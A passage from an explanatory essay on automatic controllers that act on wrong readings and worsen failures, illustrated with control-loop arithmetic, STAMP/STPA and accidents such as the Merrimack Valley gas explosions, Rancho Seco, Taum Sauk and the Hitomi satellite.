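# When automatic control misreads a failure and makes it worse

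## How a control loop works, and how a wrong diagnosis turns it against its purpose

An automatic controller is a device or program that holds a quantity, such as temperature, pressure or speed, near a chosen value without a person adjusting it. It measures the quantity, compares the measurement with the target and acts to reduce the difference. Gas networks, aircraft, power stations, satellites and data centres all depend on this process. If the measurement is wrong, or the rule that interprets it is wrong, the controller may push the system towards the harm it is meant to prevent.

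A home heating system with a thermostat has all the parts of a control loop. The thermometer on the wall is the sensor, and the temperature the resident picks, say 20 degrees, is the setpoint. A circuit, the controller, compares the two temperatures and switches the furnace, the actuator, on or off. The house, including its air, walls and leaky windows, is the process. Heat from the furnace eventually reaches the thermometer, and the new reading determines whether the furnace keeps burning. Engineers call this a closed loop, or feedback loop, because each action affects the next measurement.

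Suppose a cracked window chills the thermometer while the rest of the house is warm. The furnace keeps running. The thermostat isn't broken, and its action would be right if the house were cold. Every response implies a diagnosis, because the controller acts as if the world were in a state where that response would help. A gas regulator that opens when its reading falls acts as if the pressure has really fallen. The regulator may be only a spring and a diaphragm, so it is the engineers who chose the rule who make that assumption.

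The safety researcher Richard Cook observed that people who run software see only representations of the system on a screen, never the system itself. A December 2024 blog post, *Your lying virtual eyes*, extends the point to machinery, where a component that acts on another's signal has no access to the true state either.

A control system has to interpret even a missing signal. The post recounts the 2008 crash of a Learjet 60 in South Carolina. Under-inflated tyres burst during take-off and damaged sensors in the wheel well, and the pilots used reverse thrust to try to stop the plane. Without good signals from the sensors, the control logic treated reverse thrust as unsafe, which it would have been in flight, and moved the engines to forward thrust. When the pilots called for more reverse thrust, they got more forward thrust. Four people died. Learjet's engineers had good reason to choose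 this fail-safe default (the action a system takes when it loses power or a signal, or when its data may be unreliable). It stops a malfunction from deploying the reversers in the air.

### A valve with a dead sensor

A little arithmetic shows how fast such a mistake can grow. Take a valve that feeds gas into a pipe. Let its opening run from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open), and measure pressure on a similar scale, so that a half-open valve normally gives a pressure of 0.5, which is also the setpoint. The controller moves the valve by this rule:

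valve speed = k × (setpoint − reading), with k = 0.1 per second

With a working sensor, the loop settles. If customers light their stoves and the pressure drops to 0.4, the gap is 0.1 and the valve starts to open at 0.01 per second. The gap then halves about every seven seconds, and the valve slows down with it. The valve stops a little wider open than before, with the pressure back at 0.5.

If the reading sticks at 0, the gap stays at 0.5. The valve opens at 0.05 per second, going from half open to fully open in 10 seconds. The true pressure doubles in that time, but the calculation doesn't use it, so the valve would move the same way if the pressure were falling or had risen tenfold. The valve stops only at saturation, when it can open no further.

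This is an integral controller, whose output is a running total of past gaps. Engineers like it because if the output and the gap both settle at constant values, the gap must be zero. *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook (Åström and Murray, 2020), gives the proof. If the constant gap were not zero, the running total would keep growing, so the output would not have settled. The proof assumes nothing about the process except that a resting point exists. A dead sensor removes the resting point because the gap can never reach zero, so the output keeps growing until the hardware stops it.

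A purely proportional controller keeps no running total. It sets the valve's position directly, as a gain multiplied by the present gap, which leaves a permanent error. In Åström and Murray's example, the quantity falls short of its target by a half, a third or a sixth when the gain is 1, 2 or 5. With a gain of 1, such a controller on the gas valve normally holds the pressure at 0.25 instead of 0.5. When the reading sticks at 0, the valve moves to half open and stays there. That response is also wrong, but its size depends only on the gain and doesn't grow with time.

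A proportional controller contains the damage only if its gain is low, and a low gain makes it a poor regulator. With a gain of 2, the same dead reading opens the valve fully at once, without the integral controller's 10-second delay. Industrial users mostly accept the running total because it eliminates the error. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, in which 98% of the controllers combined proportional and integral terms.

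The running total can also stay too high after the fault is fixed. Suppose software calculates the valve's position and the valve follows it. If the sensor is dead for a minute, the calculated position climbs to 3.5, although the valve stopped at 1. Someone then repairs the sensor, which correctly reads 1.0, twice the setpoint. The calculated position falls at 0.05 per second, so it takes 50 seconds to get back down to 1, and the valve doesn't begin to close until then. Engineers call this windup. Calerga's *PID Windup*, a teaching note, explains that saturation breaks the feedback loop and that the control signal may then stay saturated for a long time. Control Global's *The power of external-reset feedback* adds that when the loop closes again, a wound-up controller drives the controlled quantity away from its steady state. Designers have standard remedies for windup, but these deal with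 the excess in the total and don't correct the false reading that caused it.

A stuck sensor cuts the loop, and the valve then moves at a constant speed. If the loop is intact but reversed, the controller's own action makes the reading worse, so each correction leads to a stronger one. Suppose that each further opening of the valve lowers the reading by the same amount. The valve's distance from its proper position then doubles about every seven seconds, and an initial error of 0.01 becomes a fully open valve in about 39 seconds. The valve moves so slowly at first that an observer might easily miss it.

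### Accidents as control problems

The controller itself does not break in any of these examples. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has built a general theory of accidents around that observation, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a control problem, whereas safety engineers traditionally treated an accident as a chain of failures and tried to prevent it with more reliable parts and barriers between failures. In STAMP, a system stays safe as long as its controls enforce certain constraints, such as a maximum reactor pressure. An accident happens when they do not, whether or not any part has failed.

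The important term here is the process model, which is whatever the controller assumes about the state of the process. In a person it is a mental model, and in software it may be a few stored variables. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, find a process model even in a simple regulator, because its tuning settings reflect assumptions about how the process responds. On that view, the gas valve's setting of k = 0.1 is an assumption about gas pipes that can be wrong.

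Their examples include the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was supposed to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensitive sensors on the legs. Unfolding the legs produced a false signal in those sensors, so the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Each part had done what its designers specified, but the software's process model showed the spacecraft on the ground while it was still in the air. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a thruster controller with the same mismatch.

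Analysts use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to apply the theory to a design. They first decide which losses and hazards to consider. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and work backwards to what might cause each one. An action can be unsafe in four ways, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* illustrates with a chemical reactor. In the reactor, a catalyst starts a reaction that releases heat, and water carries the heat away. While the catalyst is flowing, the computer might never open the water valve, might close it, might open it too late, or might stop opening it halfway.

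The last step matters most for misdiagnosis, because that is where analysts work out how the process model came to be wrong. Leveson and Thomas give four causes: the feedback is false, it is correct but the controller misinterprets or ignores it, it arrives late or never, or the designers never provided it. One of their examples is an automatic brake on a landing aircraft. The anti-skid system can make the wheel-speed signal drop to zero for a moment. The signal is accurate, but a controller that equates stopped wheels with a stopped aircraft will withhold the brakes during the landing. On a wet runway the wheels may hydroplane, so no touchdown signal arrives and the process model stays at "in flight". Leveson and Thomas single out controllers that fill in a default value when feedback is missing, which is close to what happened on the Learjet.

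Most of the praise for STPA comes from the people who developed it. The best comparison Leveson can point to concerns a single fertiliser plant. Before the plant started up, an experienced team examined it using HAZOP, the process industry's usual review, which looks for deviations from intended operation. The team produced 436 actions but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire found the flaw with less than half the people and less than half the time. The result is striking, but it comes from one plant, and Leveson concedes that there are very few scientific comparisons and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses. STPA is also designed for worst-case analysis, so it can show that a misdiagnosis is possible but gives no estimate of how often to expect one. The distinction between a broken part and a wrong process model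 is useful regardless of how well STPA performs.

### Which accidents count

From here on, an accident counts as harmful misdiagnosis if automation acted, it acted on a wrong reading of an anomaly, and its action added to the harm. Testing the third condition means comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the automation had done nothing. For example, if the gas valve had stayed half open when its sensor died, the pressure would have stayed at 0.5. The Learjet and the Mars Polar Lander meet all three conditions.

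Some accidents look similar but do not involve a wrong diagnosis. Thomas, in *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction*, describes China Airlines Flight 006, on which the autopilot compensated for a faulty engine until it reached its limits, without notifying the pilots. When they saw the aircraft begin to turn, they disengaged the autopilot, and the aircraft went into a nosedive. The autopilot had corrected in the right direction but had too little authority, which is the largest effect that a controller is able and permitted to have on the process. More authority would help with that problem, but it would increase the harm done by a controller that has misread the situation.

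At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, human operators misread a failure. A relief valve had stuck open, but they took an unlit lamp to mean that it was closed. The lamp showed only whether the valve's solenoid had power. STAMP treats human and automated controllers alike, and the structure of the mistake is the same. The remedies differ because a person can become suspicious and look for another gauge (there was a relevant one, behind a seven-foot instrument panel), whereas a simple regulator makes only the checks that someone built into it.

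Sabotage is also a separate matter. Leveson and Thomas note that an attacker could fake the wheel-speed signal and leave the automatic brake with the same wrong process model as a wet runway would. But unlike a blocked sensor, an attacker can choose the most damaging false reading and change it when the defenders respond.

The explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014 is harder to place. As Leveson tells it, the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its maximum level, and an automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas from a runaway reaction, one that everybody at the plant believed to be impossible. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. The automation certainly made things worse. But the liquid level really was too high, so the protection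 system had read its own signal correctly, and the trouble lay in a side effect that its designers had not foreseen. By the definition above Moerdijk just misses. (The operators, who added heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly, did misread the situation, but they were people.)

### How the harm grows

One wrong command was enough to destroy the Mars Polar Lander. In other cases the controller escalates, meaning that its action grows in size, number, reach or force while the misdiagnosis persists. The gas valve can illustrate all four forms of escalation.

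The valve with the dead sensor is an example of accumulation, in which a single action continues and its effect builds for as long as the reading stays wrong. This happened in 2018 with gas regulators in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts, whose sensing lines were still connected to a disused main. The total effect depends on how long the action continues and on the actuator's limit.

A controller that repeats its correction might open the valve by a tenth of its full range, wait two seconds, check the reading and open it by another tenth. Each step may be small enough to pass any safety review, but five of them take the valve from half open to fully open. Limiting the size of each step therefore gives little protection unless something also limits the number of steps.

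Some controllers switch to a stronger actuator when the first one doesn't correct the reading. For example, if the valve is fully open and the reading is still 0, a rule may start a compressor. This makes sense if the first response was too weak. But the reading also stays at 0 if the controller misdiagnosed the fault, and the controller can't distinguish the two cases from the reading alone. Japan's Hitomi satellite switched from spinning wheels to thrusters in this way in 2016 and broke apart.

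Finally, the problem can spread to other controllers. The wide-open valve draws heavily on a supply line shared with other districts, so the pressure in that line falls. The neighbouring regulators, whose sensors work, correctly measure the drop and open their own valves, which lowers the supply pressure further and makes every regulator on the line open wider. Repairing the first regulator's sensor, the only one that was broken, may no longer be enough to return the others to normal.

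## When the sensor no longer measures the process

Shortly before four in the afternoon on 13 September 2018, two gas regulators in Lawrence, Massachusetts, opened fully and stayed open, like the valve with the dead sensor. They were no longer sensing the pressure they were meant to control. Houses burned and exploded in Lawrence and two neighbouring towns. Investigators later tested the regulators and found nothing wrong with them.

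### Two regulators on an abandoned main

The gas network in this part of the Merrimack Valley dated from the early 1900s, and its owner, Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, was replacing the old cast-iron mains with plastic ones. It was a low-pressure network, meaning that gas in the street main is at nearly the same pressure as gas at the stove. Fourteen regulator stations fed it, each reducing the pressure from about 75 psig (pounds per square inch above the surrounding air) to about 0.5 psig. High-pressure networks have another regulator at every customer's meter, so excess pressure in the main seldom reaches the appliances. This network had no regulators at the meters, so only the stations protected customers' appliances from gas at about 150 times the usual pressure.

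Each station had two regulators in series, a "worker" that controlled the pressure and a "monitor" that backed it up. Each regulator sensed the pressure in the downstream main through a narrow pipe called a sensing line. If the worker jammed open and the pressure in the main rose, the monitor would detect the rise through its own sensing line and close far enough to limit it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) traces the disaster to where those sensing lines connected to the gas main. At the Winthrop Avenue station, both lines ran to the cast-iron main. By late 2016 the company had laid a plastic main along the same street. It then joined the two mains, so both were at the same pressure. City paving restrictions delayed the rest of the job for more than a year. On the day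 of the accident, a crew about half a mile from the station finished the new connections, closed the valves on a small bypass pipe that still linked the two mains, and cut the bypass.

From then on the sensing lines measured a pipe that no longer supplied anyone. Its pressure fell, and both regulators opened to bring it back up. The extra gas went into the plastic main, where it couldn't affect the reading, so the regulators kept opening until they were fully open. The crew watched the gauge on the plastic main climb past its expected range. A fitting blew off into a worker's hand, and within minutes the crew could see smoke in several directions.

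A pressure reading of zero is extreme but possible for this kind of regulator, and if it were true, the regulator should open fully. Engineers accept the risk of a false reading because a falling reading nearly always means that customers are drawing more gas.

Pressure gauges elsewhere in the network were still measuring the right pipes. They sent their readings to a control centre in Columbus, Ohio, owned by Columbia's parent company, NiSource, where records show a sudden rise at 3:57 p.m. The first high-pressure alarm came from South Lawrence at 4:04, at 15.02 inches of water column, a unit used for very low pressures. The normal pressure was 12 inches. A second alarm came from Andover at 4:05, at 16.94 inches. The controller on duty acknowledged both and phoned a technician in Massachusetts at 4:06. The controller could do little else from Ohio, because the system displayed pressures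 but could not close valves. At 4:08 another alarm from Andover showed that the pressure had reached the maximum allowed for the network.

Lawrence's fire department got word at 4:11, and at 4:16 the technician reported smoke and explosions in the distance. Other technicians were already driving out to check 14 stations without knowing which one was at fault. At 4:30, 33 minutes after the pressure began to rise, one of them heard a large flow of gas through the regulators at Winthrop Avenue, turned down their setpoints and isolated them. At 5:19 a gauge at a house near the work site still showed 2.5 psi, about five times normal.

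Most of the damage came from fires that began at gas appliances. When one house exploded, its chimney fell and killed an 18-year-old man in a vehicle. Twenty-two people went to hospital. The fires and explosions damaged 131 structures and destroyed at least five homes, and officials asked more than 50,000 residents to evacuate. If the two regulators had stayed in the positions they held at 3:57, the pressure would probably have drifted a little as people turned their stoves on and off.

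The NTSB had good reason to name weak engineering management at Columbia as the probable cause. In 2015 NiSource had warned its staff in a notice about this exact mechanism. If a sensing line breaks or loses its connection, the regulator opens further, and the result may be catastrophic. The notice required consulting specialists about any digging within 25 feet of a regulator station, but the crew in Lawrence was working more than 2,000 feet from the station and never touched a sensing line. The notice addressed the danger of excavators hitting pipes, but staff needed to know which valves could cut off the stretch of main where the sensing lines ended.

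Several people had known that the sensing lines needed to move. A construction leader mentioned it in an email in October 2016, and a contract inspector later swore that he had discussed it with that leader, but nobody turned it into a work order. The field engineer who planned the job relied largely on a mapping system that didn't show sensing lines, and a supervisor in the department that maintained the regulators told investigators that only the newest stations had drawings of the lines. The failure was therefore partly in the company's own model of the process. Its plans showed a main that the crew could safely abandon and omitted the regulators' two inputs.

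### Why the second regulator did not help

Two regulators in series look like strong protection. Suppose that each has one chance in a thousand of failing open in a given year. If the failures are independent, both fail together about once in a million years. Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from an event that affects both, such as the loss of the main they both measure. They then fail together about once in 10,000 years, a hundred times as often. A third regulator with its sensing line on the same main would barely change that figure. (The numbers are invented. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction, here one tenth, the beta factor.)

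This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts at once. The NTSB uses the related term "common mode failure" and notes that isolating the cast-iron main disabled both regulators simultaneously. The monitor regulator had its own valve and sensing line, which protected against a jammed worker regulator or a crushed line but not against a false pressure that reached both regulators.

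The station complied with the rules. Federal regulations required that no single incident, such as an explosion in the vault or damage by a vehicle, should disable both the regulator and its backup. The engineering code added the same requirement for damage to any one sensing line. At Winthrop Avenue there was no explosion or line damage, and both lines correctly measured the pressure where they ended.

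Similar accidents had happened before. In August 1977, a gas company in El Paso, Texas, closed two valves to replace a length of cast-iron main. The regulators' sensing lines were attached to the isolated section, where the pressure fell to zero, so the regulators opened and let gas at 20 psig into a network meant for six ounces per square inch. The gas reached more than 750 customers' service lines and started fires, though nobody died. The NTSB calls the case "nearly identical" to the one in Massachusetts. In Centralia, Missouri, in 1982, a backhoe tore off a sensing line. The regulator opened, and the gas that followed destroyed 12 buildings.

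These cases don't show how often this kind of failure happens. The NTSB lists seven earlier accidents over 50 years in which high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure system, but only those in El Paso and Centralia happened because a regulator had lost its pressure measurement. In others, a worker opened the wrong valve, a crew drilled into the wrong pipe, or water flooded a vault and held a regulator open. Still, the list shows that a company could fail to anticipate a mistake that another company had made in Texas 41 years earlier.

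### A backup that needed no electricity

On 9 September 2010, a control fault also sent too much gas into a pipe that later burst in San Bruno, California, but a separate device limited the rise in pressure. The pipe, Line 132, was a 30-inch transmission line owned by the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E). About 39 miles from the site of the burst, a crew at PG&E's Milpitas Terminal was working on an uninterruptible power supply, which is meant to keep instruments running through a power cut. The supply malfunctioned, and valves that regulated the pressure in Line 132 opened fully.

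Official accounts differ on why the valves opened. NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2010), issued five weeks after the accident, gives the power supply's output as about 7 volts instead of 24. On this account, the valve lost its electronic command signal and moved to fully open "as designed". The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), repeated that explanation in its *Description of the September 9, 2010, San Bruno Gas Transmission Pipe Rupture*. A later CPUC decision traced the fault to a short circuit at 5:21 p.m. that cut power to the pressure sensors, and attributed the valves' opening to that loss of power.

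The difference matters for diagnosis because a valve that moves to a preset position when it loses its command is following a fail-safe default. If the pressure gauges lose power but the controller doesn't, the controller may interpret the dead signal as very low pressure and open the valve, much as the regulators in Lawrence did. The later account is probably the better guide, since it is based on a longer investigation and identifies the instruments that lost power. It points to false low readings, although the commission doesn't describe what the controllers received.

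The person doing the work at Milpitas did not know what to expect. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to PG&E, describes how a technician there phoned the control centre twice that afternoon with questions, including whether the valves would fail closed. The valves failed open at 5:22 p.m., and the workers at the terminal learned of it three minutes later from an operator in San Francisco. In another letter, NTSB found that critical components at Milpitas were "susceptible to single-point failures".

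The backup, an over-protection valve, still worked. It limited the pressure to about 386 psig according to CPUC's first account, though CPUC's later decision gives a peak of at least 396 psig. The valve required no electronic input, so it did not depend on the electrical supply that had caused the main control's error, whereas the monitor regulator in Lawrence received the same false reading as the worker regulator.

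The pipe still burst at 6:11 p.m. The main cause was a defective seam weld, which was visibly flawed when PG&E installed the section in 1956. The flaw grew over the years until an increase in pressure broke the weld. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB listed the weld and the poor quality control behind it first, then PG&E's failure to detect and remove the section. It cited the electrical work only as the source of the pressure increase. In 2008 PG&E had deliberately raised the pressure to 400 psig, slightly more than it reached on the day of the accident.

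NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) reports that the ruptured section weighed about 3,000 pounds. The explosion threw it 100 feet. Eight people died, and the fire destroyed 38 homes. The automation triggered the rupture of a pipe that was already failing, so San Bruno is weak evidence of the harm a misreading can do by itself. It is better evidence for the value of the backup, because with a sound weld the malfunction would probably have led only to some alarms and a valve repair.

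PG&E's control centre, unlike the one in Columbus, could also close some valves remotely. But it did not close the remote valves nearest the fire until about 7:29, more than an hour after the rupture, because its staff had no clear division of duties and were slow to connect the fire with the trouble at Milpitas.

### One power supply, several false readings

In a large plant, one electrical fault can send false readings to several control loops at once. Two nuclear plants, Rancho Seco in California and Crystal River 3 in Florida, had accidents of this kind within two years of each other. Both had reactors designed by Babcock & Wilcox. In these reactors, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to two steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, into steam that drives a turbine. The steam generators can't keep removing the core's heat if the feedwater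 stops, and the reactor cools too fast if they receive too much. A single Integrated Control System adjusted the reactor's power, the feedwater and the turbine together. It took its readings of temperature, pressure, flow and water level from what the industry calls non-nuclear instrumentation.

On 20 March 1978 an operator at Rancho Seco who was replacing a burnt-out bulb in a push button dropped the new one into the open socket. The bulb caused a short circuit that cut power to part of the instrumentation and corrupted about two-thirds of its signals. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Cooldown Rate Exceeds Limit Following Reactor Trip at Rancho Seco*, the control system responded to the false signals by cutting the feedwater to zero. Pressure rose until the reactor shut down automatically. An auxiliary pump started, as it should, but its valves stayed shut because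 the level instruments indicated that the steam generators still had water. Both generators boiled dry within nine minutes. The commission later catalogued the event as a possible precursor to a severe accident.

Then one false level reading happened to drift downwards. When it crossed the threshold for low water, the control system opened a valve and cold water entered one of the empty generators. The reactor's pressure dropped so far that a separate safety system started and sent water to both generators. The safety system had correctly detected low pressure, but the control system had caused it by acting on a false reading. Without instruments they could trust, the operators kept the water flowing until power returned, 70 minutes after the shutdown. By then the generators had overflowed into the steam lines.

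The danger had changed from too little cooling to too much. Rapid cooling stresses a reactor's thick steel vessel, especially while the pressure inside is high, and years of radiation make the steel more brittle. The NRC's *Rancho Seco Cooldown Incident of 3/20/78* records a temperature drop from 590°F to 285°F (310°C to 141°C) in an hour, and attributes part of it to the operators' decision to restart the main feedwater pumps. The plant exceeded its cooling limits, but NRC staff concluded that the vessel was undamaged. They considered the safety implications minimal only because the plant was so new.

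A later NRC review judged the incident more serious, concluding that it could have damaged the core if events had gone slightly differently, even without further failures. According to the precursor record, water could get into the dry generators only if the faulty instrument drifted in the right direction, as it did at Rancho Seco, or if an operator opened the valves while the gauges indicated that the generators already had water.

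Crystal River 3 was at full power on 26 February 1980 when a misaligned circuit card shorted a 24-volt supply. NRC's *Partial Loss of Non-Nuclear Instrument System Power Supply During Operation* (1980) includes a timed record of what followed. Several readings changed at once, and the control system responded to each one separately.

| Reading | Change when the power failed | What the control system did |
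|---|---|---|
| Average coolant temperature | Fell to 570°F | Withdrew control rods, which raised the reactor's power to 103% |
| Temperature of coolant leaving the core, and coolant flow | Fell to 570°F and to 40 million pounds an hour | Cut feedwater almost to zero |
| Steam pressure at the turbine | Rose to 900 psig | Opened the turbine valves slightly |

Each action would have been appropriate if the reading that prompted it had been true, but together they raised the reactor's output while removing its means of cooling. The reactor shut down on high pressure 14 seconds after the fault, so the shutdown system evidently still had a working pressure measurement.

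In the gas accidents, the dead reading was at the extreme end of the scale, where a simple check for impossible or unlikely numbers might have caught it. At Crystal River, the dead readings settled at ordinary values, probably because zero volts stood for the middle of each instrument's range. The temperature reading for coolant entering the core also went to 570°F, from a normal 557°F. Each temperature was plausible on its own, but they could not all be right, because coolant in a reactor at full power must leave the core hotter than it enters. Checking each signal alone would have missed this, but comparing them would have revealed it.

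The power failure also opened a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system and disabled the circuit that should have closed it. A valve of the same kind had stuck open at Three Mile Island eleven months earlier. This time an alarm showed that the tank collecting the valve's discharge was filling up, and the operators shut a second valve behind the relief valve after two and a half minutes. When emergency pumps then started, the operators left them running. About 70% of the instrumentation was dead or inaccurate, and the NRC agreed that they had too little information to justify stopping the pumps. As a result, some 43,000 gallons of reactor water spilled into the containment building, but a survey team found no radiation above background levels off the site.

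A few days later NRC wrote to every operator of a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. NRC's *Crystal River 3 Reactor Trip from Approximately 100% Full Power* (1980) asks how an operator who has lost instrument power determines which information is reliable. It also refers to a similar event in November 1979 at another plant, Oconee 3, where the fault was further upstream, in a device that supplied both the control system and part of the instrumentation.

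Such failures continued. NRC described another partial loss of instrument power at Rancho Seco in March 1984. On 26 December 1985 the plant's control system lost power, and *Loss of integrated control system power and overcooling transient at Rancho Seco* records that the reactor kept overcooling until the power came back 26 minutes later. NRC found that the plant had responded almost identically in January 1979, and still regarded the 1978 overcooling, caused by a dropped bulb, as the most severe in the plant's history. The 1979 and 1985 events are related to the other failures but differ in that the controller lost its own power rather than simply acting on false readings.

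These control loops shared a power supply, which carries no measurement and is easy to leave out of a diagram. A diagram that showed each loop separately, with its own sensor, controller and valve, would make them look independent.

### Sensors that still worked but had moved

The sensors at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri, never stopped sending readings. The plant stored energy by pumping water into a mountaintop reservoir at night and releasing it through turbines when demand was high. In 2004 its owner, AmerenUE, relined the reservoir and installed new level sensors. Three pressure sensors hung deep in the water inside a protective pipe, and the control system used their average reading.

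A sensor of this type measures the pressure of the water above it, from which the control system calculates the surface level. The calculation assumes that the sensor stays at a fixed height. Suppose that the pipe comes loose and bends, and the sensors rise by four feet. There are now four feet less water above them, so the calculated level is four feet too low. The pumps, which should stop at the target, run until the water is four feet over it. Averaging three sensors removes random errors that differ between them, but sensors in the same pipe move together, and the average is wrong by the same four feet. (The figure is only an illustration.)

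Tests for a missing signal or unlikely values would not detect this fault, because the reading still rises when the pumps run and falls when the turbines run. The pumps also stop at what appears to be the right level.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licensed the plant, states in an order that water spilled over the reservoir's wall on 25 September 2005, and that AmerenUE discovered two days later that its instruments were giving inaccurate readings (FERC, 2006). Water Power Magazine reports that the staff of Missouri's utility regulator found that the company had known for more than two months that the sensors had broken free of their anchoring and had "unaccountably failed to make repairs". The staff also criticised AmerenUE for routinely running the plant with too small a margin of safety.

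On 14 December the pumps overfilled the reservoir again. At about 5:16 a.m. a 680-foot section of its embankment gave way, according to the US Geological Survey's study of the flood (USGS, 2006). More than a billion gallons of water ran down the mountain, destroying a house in the state park below and injuring the five people who lived there, three of them children.

As a backup, Taum Sauk had separate probes, in their own pipe, that were supposed to stop the pumps when water touched them. They worked on a different principle from the faulty pressure sensors and didn't depend on the calculated level. But the reservoir's wall was not level. In slides for a later safety workshop, FERC (2020) explains that the probes sat higher than the lowest points of the wall, so water could pour over those points before it reached the probes.

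## When the controller rejects correct evidence

At Taum Sauk, the control system never received a correct warning from the backup probes. In other accidents, correct evidence reaches the software, but a rule discards it because it differs too much from what the software has already calculated. Japan's Hitomi satellite broke up in 2016 after such a rule, which its designers had good reasons to include, rejected data from its star tracker.

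### Predict, measure, correct

A satellite's gyroscopes measure how fast it is turning, many times a second, but they don't show which way it points. A star tracker, which is a camera that recognises patterns of stars, does show the direction. Its readings come less often and vary more from one to the next, and they stop when the Earth blocks the view. Engineers therefore add a state estimator, software that combines measurements and a model into a best guess of the true state, and the controller acts on that guess. (An AI agent's written notes about the system it is repairing can play the same role.)

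The estimator works in a cycle. It predicts the present angle by taking its last estimate and adding the rotation that the gyroscopes have measured since. When the star tracker supplies a measurement, the estimator moves its prediction part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is the gain. At 0 the measurement has no effect, and at 1 it replaces the prediction. The Kalman filter, the standard estimator in spacecraft, calculates the gain from P, the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error), and R, the variance of the measurement:

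K = P / (P + R)

Suppose the prediction is 10.0 degrees with a typical error of 0.2, so P is 0.04. The star tracker gives 10.3 degrees with a typical error of 0.1, so R is 0.01. The gain K is then 0.8, and the new estimate is 10.24 degrees. The filter lowers the variance to (1 − K) × P, or 0.008, because the estimate now combines two sources of information. The variance grows again until the next measurement, as prediction errors build up.

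A combined estimate can be much more accurate than the individual measurements that go into it. MICROSCOPE was a French satellite that tested whether different materials fall at the same rate. *MICROSCOPE Satellite and its Drag-Free and Attitude Control System* (2020) reports that, at the frequency that mattered for the experiment, the combined estimate had about one-fiftieth the error of the star tracker alone.

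Designers commonly add a test that each measurement must pass before the filter uses it. The test divides the squared difference by the variance that the filter expects the difference to have:

(measurement − prediction)² / (P + R)

If the result exceeds a limit, the filter discards the measurement. A limit of 9 allows three standard deviations, or 0.67 degrees with the figures above. Random error alone would push about one in 370 sound measurements past that limit.

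Star trackers sometimes give false readings. Over the South Atlantic, where the Earth's radiation belts come unusually low, energetic particles strike the camera's detector and temporarily look like stars, as *The BRITE Constellation nanosatellite mission* (2016) describes. With a gain of 0.8, a single reading 50 degrees out would shift the estimate by 40 degrees, and the controller would start turning the satellite.

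Carpenter and D'Souza (2025) also give a mathematical reason for the test in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*. The test is unnecessary for linear systems, which Kalman's original equations describe. But most real spacecraft need an extended Kalman filter, which approximates curves by straight lines, and a large correction can take the filter outside the range where the approximation holds. Carpenter and D'Souza therefore call the test essential for these filters. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) lists dozens of early missions, well over a hundred Space Shuttle flights and numerous robotic missions that used extended Kalman filters, with no failure ever attributed to one.

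The test can reject correct measurements because it measures their distance from the prediction, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the prediction above is 1 degree off while P is still 0.04. A perfect measurement then differs from the prediction by 1 degree, which is beyond the limit of 0.67, and the filter discards it. The prediction stays wrong, so the filter probably discards the next perfect measurement too.

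Carpenter and D'Souza recommend giving each type of measurement a setting with three options: apply the test, always reject, or always accept. They also advise letting operators reset the variance while keeping the estimate when the filter has become overconfident. Both remedies require someone to notice the problem.

### A rotation that existed only in the software

The Japanese space agency, JAXA, launched the X-ray observatory Hitomi on 17 February 2016. It cost Japan about 31 billion yen, or $280 million, according to Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite*. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the observatory's last hours from brief radio contacts and simulations, so parts of the sequence are estimates.

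The trouble began with a correction to the gyroscope readings. Even a good gyroscope gives a slightly false rate, called its bias, and the error accumulates when software adds up the readings. A bias of 0.01 degrees per second makes the angle wrong by a tenth of a degree after ten seconds. Hitomi's filter estimated the bias by comparing the gyroscopes with the star tracker, then subtracted it from the readings.

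At about 3:22 a.m. Japanese time on 26 March, Hitomi finished turning from the Crab Nebula towards a distant galaxy. The Earth blocked the star tracker's view until about 4:00. At about 4:10 the tracker locked on to stars and the filter restarted with a high gain, which the designers had chosen so that observations could begin sooner. After earlier manoeuvres, the high gain had made the bias estimate jump, and further readings had quickly brought it back down. This time the tracker lost its lock almost at once, apparently because it had too few bright stars to track. The bias estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour, when the true bias was about 0.3.

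A rough calculation suggests how a few readings could do this. The tracker supplied four readings a second, each accurate to about 8.8 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). An error of that size between two consecutive readings looks like a rotation of 35 degrees per hour. Such errors average out over many readings, but Hitomi's tracker dropped out too soon for that.

The estimate now depended on the gyroscopes alone, and a bias error of 21.7 degrees per hour shifts it by 1 degree in 2 minutes 46 seconds. The star tracker resumed at about 4:14, some four minutes after the restart, when the estimate was off by about 1.4 degrees. JAXA had configured the software to ignore the tracker whenever the two differed by more than 1 degree. The software therefore rejected the correct readings and was still rejecting them at the last radio contact almost six hours later. If the tracker had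 resumed a minute and a half sooner, its readings would probably have passed the test and corrected the bias.

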